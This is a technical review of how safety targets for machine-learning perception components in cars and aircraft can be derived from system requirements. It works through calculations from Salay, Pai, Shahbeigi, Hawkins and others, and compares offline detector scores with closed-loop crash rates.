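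It is also unclear what developers should do once they have a level. Functional-safety standards use the level to select measures against software faults, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that this approach can hardly work for machine learning. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) is more optimistic and proposes quantitative criteria for components that have a SIL or ASIL. Developers would have to measure components directly to show that they meet such criteria, because following the right procedure would no longer be enough.

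### How poor a component a system can tolerate

Supporters of component metrics also argue that some components are too unreliable for any architecture to compensate for. In 2020 Lohn compared the best image classifiers with the failure rates that safety standards tolerate. The classifiers' top answer was wrong for more than one image in ten. He calculated that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the rate he associates with aviation's least demanding level. He concluded that AI had a reliability problem more than a testing problem. Classifiers have improved since, but *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly compares the typical target accuracy for AI models, 80–99%, with the tolerable hazard rates for railways, which for SIL 4 are below one per 100 million hours.

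These comparisons count every error on a single image as a failure of the whole function. Borg and colleagues' detector missed a pedestrian in about one test image in 730. At ten images a second, with a pedestrian constantly in view, that would be a miss about every 73 seconds, yet the car began braking on time in all 25 simulated scenarios. To compare accuracy per image with a hazard rate per hour, somebody must first work out how many image errors it takes to cause a hazard.

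When someone does work it out, a weaker version of the argument still holds. In Pai's six-out-of-12 vote on "No Entry" signs, again assuming independent misses, a recall of 0.9 per image means that voting reduces misses from one sign in 10 to about one in 20,000. At a recall of 0.8, the component still misses about one sign in 250, nearly 20 times the permitted rate. At 0.3, voting increases misses from 70% of signs to 88%.

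Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, reply that the right architecture may not depend on the AI for safety. Suppose engineers let an AI take over control of a plant whose proven shutdown function is independent of the control system. If the AI performs badly, the shutdown function intervenes more often. The plant becomes less reliable but no more dangerous, provided that neither the AI nor anything added with it can interfere with the shutdown function. Engineers then need evidence of that independence and much less evidence about the AI.

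For systems without a separate safety function, Winther and Fredriksen propose a monitor that hands control back to the old software. Engineers would have to show that the monitor switches over before the system becomes unsafe, that the old software can then keep it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable that software.

A separate safety monitor works well for a chemical plant, where a simple sensor can detect rising pressure. For cars, Winther and Fredriksen suggest using simple rules with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to avoid collisions, though they acknowledge that their example is simplified. A rule that brakes for any object ahead would deal with someone standing in the lane, but it can't easily distinguish a person about to step off the kerb from a signpost. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no output for a monitor to block,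 so the monitor needs its own way of finding pedestrians. If the AI is a key part of the safety function, Winther and Fredriksen agree that engineers need evidence about the AI itself.

### From a measured component to a safe one

Early testing, fault-finding and the needs of suppliers are good reasons to measure components, but they do not justify calling a component safe, as the steering lock shows. ZVEI considers eight ways in which the lock's four components could fail and classes only three as unsafe. If the first component wrongly requests a lock while the car is moving, ZVEI classes the fault as safe because the component that makes the decision refuses to lock the steering at speed. Without that check, the same fault would be dangerous. Testing the first component can establish how often it makes the wrong request, but not whether another component will block it.

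A supplier's safety case for an element out of context claims only that the element meets certain requirements if certain assumptions hold. Salay and colleagues find a similar gap in proposals for safety cases that cover only a machine-learning component, which lack an argument linking the component to the system's requirements.

A failed component test can be more conclusive than a passed one. Suppose a safety function depends on a detector, and engineers have correctly worked out the highest miss rate the function can tolerate. If the detector exceeds that rate, they can rule out the design, but if it doesn't, they still have to check the brakes, the planning software and the assumptions of use.

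## Deriving component targets from system requirements

Engineers who take the intermediate view measure components, but they derive each metric and its target value from a system requirement. The hard part is the reasoning that links the requirement to the component target. Salay and colleagues found this reasoning missing from a safety-case template for autonomous vehicles that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2021. One sample claim in the template limits crashes to an average of 89 per million miles, with 95% confidence. Another states that the object detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't connect the two numbers, so a reader can't tell whether 87% is enough or how many crashes another percentage point would prevent.

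### From a crash rate to a single frame

Salay and colleagues connect the levels with a chain of inequalities, which they call the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). A misperception is any output of the perception component that differs from the truth. The chain starts with a limit γ on the crashes that misperceptions cause:

P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ γ

The probability is for one randomly chosen moment of driving. Moments are spaced one processed frame apart, so at ten frames a second each moment stands for a tenth of a second. The claim assumes that everything else in the car works as designed.

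Engineers then divide γ among the ways in which misperception can lead to a crash, known as hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario in which a wrong action would end in a crash with the misperceptions that would produce the wrong action. For example, a car is waiting to turn left across traffic, and its detector overlooks an oncoming car for several frames. The limits for all the patterns have to fit within the total:

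γ ≥ γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_rest

The last term covers crashes that match none of the patterns. To estimate it, Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of pre-crash scenarios from the US road-safety regulator. These scenarios cover 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% uncovered if automated cars crash in the same scenarios as the human drivers in the reports.

The limit for a single pattern is a product of three factors:

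γ_pattern ≥ (how often the scenario occurs) × (how often the misperceptions occur in it) × (how often a crash then follows)

Different people can supply these figures. The first figure comes from the vehicle's hazard analysis. The third can come from simulation, or engineers can set it to 1 to be cautious. Only the second normally changes when developers retrain the detector. Engineers must also show that no other misperceptions could cause a crash in this scenario, since multiplying these figures would not account for them.

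The middle factor depends on weather, lighting and similar conditions, which affect what the detector sees but not how the car has to move. Engineers therefore calculate it separately for each condition and add up the results:

misperception rate = Σ (rate in condition j) × (share of the scenario spent in condition j)

Developers can measure how often a detector misses a car in a single frame, but a crash usually takes a series of misses. A formula called a linking expression converts the per-frame miss rate into the probability of a dangerous series. The per-frame metric counts only misses that could contribute to such a series, so overlooking a car parked well away from the road would lower the detector's recall but would not affect this metric.

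Engineers can use the chain in both directions. They can start from γ and work out how many misses per frame are acceptable, or start from a detector's measured miss rate and estimate an upper bound on the crashes it will cause.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, in which the car approaches another that has stopped. Their detector, PointPillars, finds cars in lidar data at ten frames a second. The setting is a small city with a speed limit of 40 km/h, based on a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. A comfortable stop from that speed takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

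If the software stops detecting the stopped car, it may release the brakes and accelerate. Physical analysis and simulation show that the worst point for this to happen is 19.65 metres from the stopped car. The moving car has slowed to roughly 8 metres per second by then, but if it accelerates for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, even emergency braking can't prevent a collision. However, the detector's output first goes to a tracker, which keeps an object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the 55 frames to cause a crash.

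If p is the miss rate per frame and misses are independent, the linking expression is:

P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(55−k), for k from 14 to 55

C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres), so they treated these scenes separately. In each case they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the miss rate.

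| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of at least 14 misses, at that bound | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the results gives about 0.0001, or one dangerous series in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car. Salay and colleagues assume that such an approach occurs every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the scenario ends in 0.0022 of all frames. They also assume that every dangerous series ends in a crash:

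0.0022 × 0.0000998 × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

This probability applies to each tenth of a second, so it amounts to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, or 320 per million miles. The crash rate from this one hazard would be more than three times the limit of 89 in the earlier template.

The result is an upper bound, and most of it reflects a shortage of data. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the total, although the detector did slightly better in them. It missed the car ahead in three of the 67 frames, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be much higher. With the measured rates instead of the upper bounds, the formula gives about two crashes per million miles. However, the normal approximation behind the bound of 0.110 is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial bound at the same confidence is about 0.154, which raises the upper-bound total to roughly 5,000 crashes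 per million miles.

These results range from two to 5,000 for the same detector because the probability of 14 misses rises very steeply with p. A safety engineer would not want to approve a car on that basis. But developers can learn from the calculation that they should collect more examples of crowded scenes before they try to improve the model, which they could not have learned from an overall recall figure.

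The example also shows how much the target depends on the rest of the car. It assumes emergency braking of only 2.86 metres per second squared. Better brakes would allow a longer interruption, so the detector could miss more frames. With a shorter tracker memory, it could miss fewer.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the template and the stopped-car scenario for a camera-based detector. They identified conditions in which the detector was unreliable, such as clear nights on city streets with poor visibility, and excluded them from the operational domain. For the remaining conditions, they put the rate of hazardous misses per frame at 0.23. They multiplied this rate by the frequency of the scenario without calculating how many misses it takes to cause a crash. The result was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, which would mean a crash about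 every two kilometres.

Treating every missed stopped car as a collision would be conservative at a low miss rate, but it isn't here, although Salvi and colleagues describe it that way. Missing 14 frames out of 55 is a miss rate of about one in four, so a detector that misses 23% of frames independently would reach 14 misses in about 40% of approaches. Leaving out the linking expression therefore lowered the estimate.

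### A missed sign on the taxiway

Pai applies the same approach to the aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs. The system and its failure budgets come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The pilot remains the main protection against a wrong turn, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

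The derivation changes units several times, and the steps need checking:

- An average flight lasts four hours, so 10⁻³ per hour corresponds to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight.
- The budget for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Despite the matching digit, this is only a tenth of the previous figure. It makes sense if the other nine tenths are for other causes, such as hardware faults.
- An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, which halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

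Pai gives the last figure sometimes "per flight" and sometimes "per taxi operation", and mentions the length of the flight as another reason for halving it. But the flight's length plays no part in this step, because dividing a limit per flight by the number of signs per flight gives a limit per sign. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ were meant for a whole flight with two signs, each sign would get only 10⁻⁴. The effect on the final target is small.

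The next figure is the window of 12 images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 metres per second, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. It therefore travels about 46 metres before braking starts and another 20 metres while it stops. The camera has to recognise a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds at top taxiing speed. Twelve images in that time would fit a rate of about ten a second.

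The component needs six detections to confirm a sign, so it fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more images. With a miss rate of p per image and independent misses:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12−k), for k from 7 to 12

This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. With the stricter limit of 10⁻⁴ per sign, p would be about 0.111. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which satisfies both limits.

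How many images the model may miss depends on the number of detections required to confirm a sign, and six was a choice rather than a derived result. If five were enough, the model could miss about 17% of images; if seven were needed, it could miss only about 8%. According to Pai, the earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed the model to miss 19% of images, using a different probability distribution that it did little to justify. By the formula above, that combination misses one sign in 2,500, twice the permitted rate for signs.

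A lower threshold also makes it easier for the component to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai excludes this problem by assuming that nothing else in the scene resembles a "No Entry" sign, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The derivation therefore limits misses but gives no reason to require six detections rather than five.

One derived requirement is stricter than it needs to be to meet the safety target. Pai limits the share of missed images in a window to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, so three misses in 12 images exceed the limit. A model that misses images independently at the permitted rate of 0.1 would exceed it in about 11% of windows, yet the component would still confirm nearly all the signs in those windows. Developers who enforced the limit in every window would reject a model that meets the safety target.

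### When misses come together

The formulas for the stopped car and the taxiway sign both treat misses in different frames as independent. But 12 images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, with the same dirt on it. If the model either recognises the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them, voting does not reduce misses, and the miss rate per image itself has to be 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 620 times stricter than 0.124.

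The truth will usually lie in between. Suppose the model misses 5% of images in clear weather and 50% in fog, and that one sign in 20 appears in fog. Its average miss rate is 7.25%, which is within the 10% limit. But even if misses are independent within each kind of weather, the component overlooks 39% of the signs in fog. That is almost 2% of all signs, nearly 100 times the permitted rate.

Pai admits that successive images are correlated, so the independence condition is not met, but defends the formula on two grounds. One is that random behaviour lies between a perfect model and one that always fails, so requirements based on random misses already represent the worst tolerable case. This isn't convincing, because a model that misses a few signs in every image is more dangerous here than one with the same average miss rate but randomly scattered misses.

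Pai's better argument is that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must test the finished component on real, correlated sequences. Those tests also have to cover the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which takes far more test data. But a miss rate below the target of 0.1 doesn't show that a model meets the system requirement, although a model whose misses are independent and exceed 12.4% of images can't meet it with this vote.

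Salay and colleagues have similar doubts. They argue that when a detector misplaces an oncoming car in several frames, the errors may be independent if rain causes them, but not if the car's surface reflects badly, because that problem persists from frame to frame. In the stopped-car example, they consider it reasonable to treat missed detections as independent for typical cars but wrong for unusual ones, and they would like a separate linking expression for each.

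Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind that the detector never recognises. The measured miss rate would rise from 5.2% to about 5.3%, too small a difference to notice in a test of 1,500 frames. Yet these cars alone would cause a dangerous series in one approach in 1,000, ten times the bound that Salay and colleagues calculated for all stopped cars.

The tracker makes this imbalance worse because it drops a car only after nine misses in a row. If misses were independent and had a rate of 0.067, nine in a row would occur in about one approach in 800 million. A tracker therefore removes nearly all the danger from scattered misses, and the remaining danger comes from persistent ones. The binomial formula overstates the danger from scattered misses, because it counts 14 misses in any order, and omits persistent misses.

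In the driving simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an automated car whose perception system made artificial errors followed another vehicle. The car avoided collisions more often when the system detected the other vehicle more of the time, but the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. A target derived from collisions should therefore limit both how often and for how long a detector loses an object.

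Engineers can solve part of the problem by estimating the miss rate separately for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational domain by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each give eight situations. The car collects evidence while the component runs without controlling anything. If the estimated probability of rain is 70%, an observation counts as 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather. An overall figure for the component then weights each situation by how often it occurs.

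For each situation Herd and colleagues also calculate how much uncertainty remains after n observations:

u = W / (n + W)

W is usually 2 when the outcome is success or failure, which makes u about 0.17 after ten observations and 0.002 after 1,000. A situation with little data therefore shows high uncertainty, which a single overall rate would hide. This method would expose the weakness in the fog example above, provided somebody had included fog among the features.

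Within a situation, Herd and colleagues still assume that the failure probability is roughly constant and that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. The formula therefore gives the same low uncertainty for 1,000 observations of the same 20 pedestrians in successive frames as for observations of 1,000 different people. The method covers one component at a time, and they leave combining the results for several components to later work.

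### Keeping a car in its lane

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York trace a requirement on a whole car down to a requirement on a model's recall. They say that existing guidance, such as York's AMLAS method for assuring machine-learning components, doesn't explain how to write such requirements in practice. The car in their case study drives on a US highway at 31 metres per second and uses a camera to stay in the middle of its lane.

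The requirements form a chain:

- The car shall stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The error in its estimated position across the lane shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- The software shall not rely on old lane markings for more than 0.94 seconds when it can't see new ones.
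- The model shall have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

The 0.66-metre figure comes from the widths of the car and the lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. The limit on consecutive frames is clearly better than an average error rate, because a car can tolerate a brief error but not a lasting one. Shahbeigi and colleagues also distinguish errors by their effect. For instance, a false lane marking nearer to the car than the real one is more dangerous than one farther away.

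The derivation is weakest where it sets the model's required accuracy. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that once the model has made an error, another becomes more likely, by a factor of 1.05 per frame. They require the failure probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and conclude that the initial failure rate must be below 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards in the design and the results of validation to justify this, but give no calculation.

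The figure of 0.027 is doubtful. One can reproduce it by multiplying 143 successive failure probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, but from the 76th frame onwards these "probabilities" exceed 1. Capping them at 1 would raise the permitted initial rate to about 0.24, so the answer depends heavily on how one models persistence. It also depends on whether 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to an hour or to each run of 143 frames. The limits in the study imply about 100 frames a second, or some 2,500 such runs an hour.

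For frames in which the model reports no marking, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a limit of 0.798 from a maximum of 94 such frames in a row. This matches a calculation that treats frames as independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A model could therefore stay within the limit while reporting no marking in more than three quarters of all frames. If those frames came in long stretches, as they might on a road with worn paint, the car would constantly go more than 0.94 seconds without a reported marking.

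The limits on recall and precision are derived from the stricter figure of 0.027. Any model that meets both limits has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the relaxed accuracy requirement of 0.889 rules out no further models, even though it is the most carefully discussed number in the chain.

Shahbeigi and colleagues' position requirement limits the mean squared error of detected markings to 0.66 metres, to match the permitted position error. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, so a model could meet the requirement and still exceed the permitted position error.

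Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that probabilities don't cover every failure. A blind spot in the model can produce errors with certainty for as long as the triggering input lasts. They want developers to eliminate such failures, and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals any failure that can be reproduced. But a model that no longer learns will repeat any error when given the same image. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the errors that an accuracy limit of 0.889 permits, so developers need a way to tell an acceptable error from a blind spot.

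The numerical limits apply to a single set of driving conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose adding others, such as rain, until the combined conditions cover the whole operational domain. Their format for requirements also includes a field for how confident engineers must be that the requirement holds, but they leave its content to a later study.

### From missed stop signs to a single score

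ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, requires engineers to refine the safety requirements for an AI system and justify why the refined versions are sufficient. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, shows how this might work for a model that recognises stop signs.

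The hazard analysis limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. To turn this limit into a component requirement, engineers would consider how many stop signs the car encounters, how many frames show each sign, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how far away it must start braking. The resulting requirement is that the component shall detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres. Hawkins doesn't give the limit on missed signs, so nobody can check whether 95% is right.

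The 95% requirement also doesn't specify how the misses are distributed. If a car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the component could miss each sign in an occasional frame, and the car would still stop at all of them. It could also miss five signs completely and recognise the other 95 in every frame. Both cases satisfy the requirement, but in the second the car drives past five stop signs without stopping.

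When there is no stop sign, the component must also correctly report none with a probability above 99% per frame. At ten frames a second, that would still permit a false detection every ten seconds on average, so the rest of the car has to filter out most false detections. The component must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with one that developers can use in training: the model's mean average precision for stop signs shall be at least 0.90. For a single class, this score is the model's precision averaged over all levels of recall. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, so the score combines misses, false detections and position errors in one number.

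Hawkins states that engineers must justify why 0.90 satisfies the three original requirements, which means converting the overlap between boxes in an image into metres on the road. No such justification is possible for at least the first requirement. A model could find 90% of the signs with no false detections and never find the other 10%. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and 0 beyond that, giving an average precision of 0.90. It would pass, although the component was supposed to detect signs in 95% of frames. A separate minimum for recall, measured at the setting the car will use, would solve this.

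Developers may also find that a model meets its target only in some conditions. In Hawkins' example, the selected model reaches the required score only when the simulated haze is no higher than the middle of its scale. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such a limitation to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Those engineers can then add another sensor, reduce the car's speed in fog or exclude dense fog from the operational domain. Each of these changes alters the assumptions behind the 95% and the 80 metres, so the engineers have to derive the component's targets again.

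## Whether component scores predict system safety

A derived target, such as Pai's recall of 0.9 per image, depends on assumptions about how a component's errors lead to harm. Researchers can check this connection more directly by scoring several components, letting a car drive with each, and comparing the scores with the crashes.

In an offline or open-loop test, a model processes recordings, and its output does not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on the output, so a mistake changes the images that follow. Many researchers have tried to make offline scores reflect danger better, but few have checked those scores against closed-loop driving.

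### Weighting errors by consequence

Ordinary scores treat a missed parked car far away like a missed cyclist just ahead. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, start from two such scores and then correct them for danger:

detection score = (MODA + MODP) / 2

MODA = 1 − (misses + false positives) / (number of real objects)

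MODP is the average overlap between the detector's boxes and the true ones. A similar formula scores tracking, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. The corrections require a tighter fit for close objects and lower the score for late detections. If the detector misses an object that the car might hit, a further factor applies: 0.9 if a collision would do almost no harm, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. Volk and colleagues chose the middle values by dividing the range into levels, so the factors don't reflect how often such injuries occur.

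In one recorded scene, Volk and colleagues increased the speeds so that a collision would follow. A detector found five of the nine objects and raised no false alarms, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56. One of the missed objects was a cyclist, and the safety score for the scene was 0.

They also compared three image detectors on real recordings from the public KITTI dataset and on three simulated roads. Each cell in the table below gives the mean average precision, then the safety score.

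| Test set | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Motorway | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 |
| Crossing | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
| Rural road | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

The two scores rank the detectors differently on all four test sets. On the motorway, RRC is worst by average precision and best by the safety score. Volk and colleagues explain that RRC found the fewest objects overall but the most of the objects relevant to safety. But no car was driven using these detectors, so the table can't show which ranking is right.

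The rural result is also hard to reproduce. RRC found 14% of the objects there and raised no false alarms, so its MODA is 0.14. Even with perfectly fitting boxes, its detection score would be at most 0.57 before the corrections, which can only lower it. Volk and colleagues report 0.79 and say that one of the two objects on this road was too far away to matter. They presumably left that object out of their calculation, although the published formulas include it.

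Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine object detection and lane detection in one score, because an error in one can make an error in the other more dangerous. Missing a car in the next lane matters more if the software has also misplaced the lane boundary. For each object they multiply a criticality c by a severity to get a weight w. For a car on a collision course, the criticality depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

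c = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

This is about 0.99 one second before the collision and 0.01 four seconds before it. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents, and for pedestrians it depends on the car's speed and the person's age. If the speed in the formula is in km/h, failing to detect an 80-year-old at 50 km/h has a severity of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a 20-year-old.

The object score gives the worst error the most influence:

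object score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Suppose the detector misses one of five cars, so recall is 0.8. If the missed car is about to hit the vehicle (criticality 1, severity 0.9) and the others are irrelevant, the object score is 0.10. If the detector misses one of the irrelevant cars instead, the score is close to 1. This assumes that detected objects add nothing to the upper sum, which is necessary for a perfect detector to score 1.

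A second formula combines the object and lane scores:

combined score = 1 − (((1 − object score)⁵ + (1 − lane score)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

The combined score depends mostly on the worse of the object and lane scores. With a perfect object score and a lane score of 0, it is 0.13. A final step lowers the combined score if the software misses an object in the lane where it places the vehicle.

Gamerdinger and colleagues give pedestrians a criticality of 1 inside a circle whose radius is about 5.6 metres at walking pace, but don't specify a value outside it. A car at 50 km/h covers 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, which is too little time to brake.

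The metric was tested on 159 scenarios that end in a collision, taken from DeepAccident, a dataset for accident prediction. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974, while the object score averaged 0.70 and the combined score 0.55. In one scenario, the detector failed at any point to detect a car approaching from the left. The F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, but the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer.

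The detections came from a statistical sensor model instead of real detectors, and the recorded vehicles collide whatever the score is. The experiment therefore confirms that the formula responds to urgency, as intended, but does not show that detectors with low scores cause more crashes. The scale is also arbitrary. Volk and colleagues label scores between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while Gamerdinger and colleagues label them "bad", though both associate them with a low probability of minor injuries.

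Both metrics are computed on a component, but their weights depend on the vehicle. Volk and colleagues look ahead for 1.1 times the braking time. For a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, this is 2.2 seconds at a speed of 10 metres per second and 4.4 seconds at 20, so the same missed object may count only for the faster car. A consequence-weighted score therefore supports the intermediate view more than the idea that a score is a fixed property of the component, to be listed on a data sheet. Unlike Salay and colleagues' risk-aware metrics, it lacks an argument linking a score of, say, 0.6 to a crash rate.

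### Letting a planner weigh the errors

Engineers can also let the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, determine which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planner on 1.2 million trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds. They run it once with the real objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two predictions differ:

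PKL = Σ D(p(position | real objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects))

The sum runs over the time steps. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of 0. Higher values are worse.

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, the nuScenes score stayed roughly the same whichever five they chose, but PKL rose if the deleted vehicles were close or fast.

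They then picked 75 scenes in which the two metrics gave opposite rankings of how dangerous two sets of errors were, and asked crowdworkers which set was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the worker chose the set that PKL ranked as more dangerous. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and the survey measured opinions about danger rather than crashes.

PKL also counts every change of plan as an error, whether or not the new plan is dangerous. One leading detector got its worst PKL score for a false positive directly ahead, which made the planner predict a stop. In a real car this would be ghost braking, which is usually less dangerous than failing to stop for a pedestrian.

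In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), PKL and average precision ranked three detectors the same overall, but differed at intersections, in dense traffic, and in rain or darkness. One detector had nearly the same average precision at a standstill and at very low speed (0.49 and 0.51), but its PKL was ten times higher at low speed. PKL therefore reflects something about the situation that average precision does not, though these results don't show that it predicts crashes better.

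### Sixteen detectors in the same car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran a test of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, giving 16 detectors. They tested each in the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in heavy traffic. The car got its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator.

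They then calculated how closely each offline score correlated with the number of collisions, ignoring the sign, so that 1 means a perfect linear relationship:

- average precision, with close objects weighted more heavily: 0.955
- nuScenes detection score: 0.907
- average precision: 0.903
- average difference between the paths planned with real and with detected objects: 0.770

The study by Schreier and colleagues is the best evidence for component metrics. Ordinary average precision correlated closely with the number of collisions, and a simple weighting by distance did slightly better. The planner-centred measure did worse, but it is simpler than PKL, which the study did not test.

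The differences between the metrics are less certain than the overall result. If the 16 detectors were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 0.75 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.907, and about 0.44 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.770. The real uncertainty is greater because the detectors come in pairs of the same type.

Other features of the design may have raised all the correlations. Including detectors saved halfway through training made the candidates more varied, and collisions are easier to predict from scores when the detectors differ a lot. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the offline scores from the same drives in which they counted collisions, so both depend on the same traffic. Calculating the scores from a separate set of recordings would have been a harder test.

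All 16 detectors worked with the same planner, and a different planner might be sensitive to different errors. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that planner-centred scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Average precision doesn't require a planner, but how well it predicts collisions may still depend on the planner in the car.

A high correlation also doesn't establish what score is safe enough, because the correlation would have been exactly the same if every detector had caused twice as many collisions. A developer could still use such a result to choose between detectors, which is valuable when an offline test takes four minutes and a simulated drive takes three days.

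### Models that steer or plan

Offline scores have predicted driving performance less well for models that control the car more directly. For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to turn camera images directly into steering angles. Offline, they measured the average squared difference from an expert's steering. In CARLA, they counted how many trips each model completed in a town it had not seen in training. Among the better-scoring half of the models, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.39.

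The average error can be misleading. In the town used for training, a model with a squared error of 0.0005 completed 68% of its trips, while one with an error of 0.0012 completed 96%. Codevilla and colleagues also examined two models with similar average errors, one of which crashed on every trip while the other usually arrived. The crashing model had made a brief but large steering mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

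The choice of test data made a large difference. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, the correlation rose to 0.77. The side cameras supply views like those a model sees after a small mistake, when it has to recover from a position that rarely appears in an expert's recordings.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the same explanation for why offline and closed-loop results disagree, and adds others. Offline tests often penalise a different but equally good manoeuvre, and the other road users in a recording don't react to the car. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller and the simulator.

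These steering models handle both perception and planning, so their poor correlations don't carry over to a pedestrian detector that feeds a separate planner. They are relevant to cars in which one trained model does nearly everything, and *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found even weaker correlations for such models across several simulated towns. Weighting errors more heavily when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator.

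Newer offline scores for planners look more promising at first. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight planners on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second planned path against recorded traffic on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.90.

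An older measure, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's, did much worse. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven planners, although the figures in their table give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

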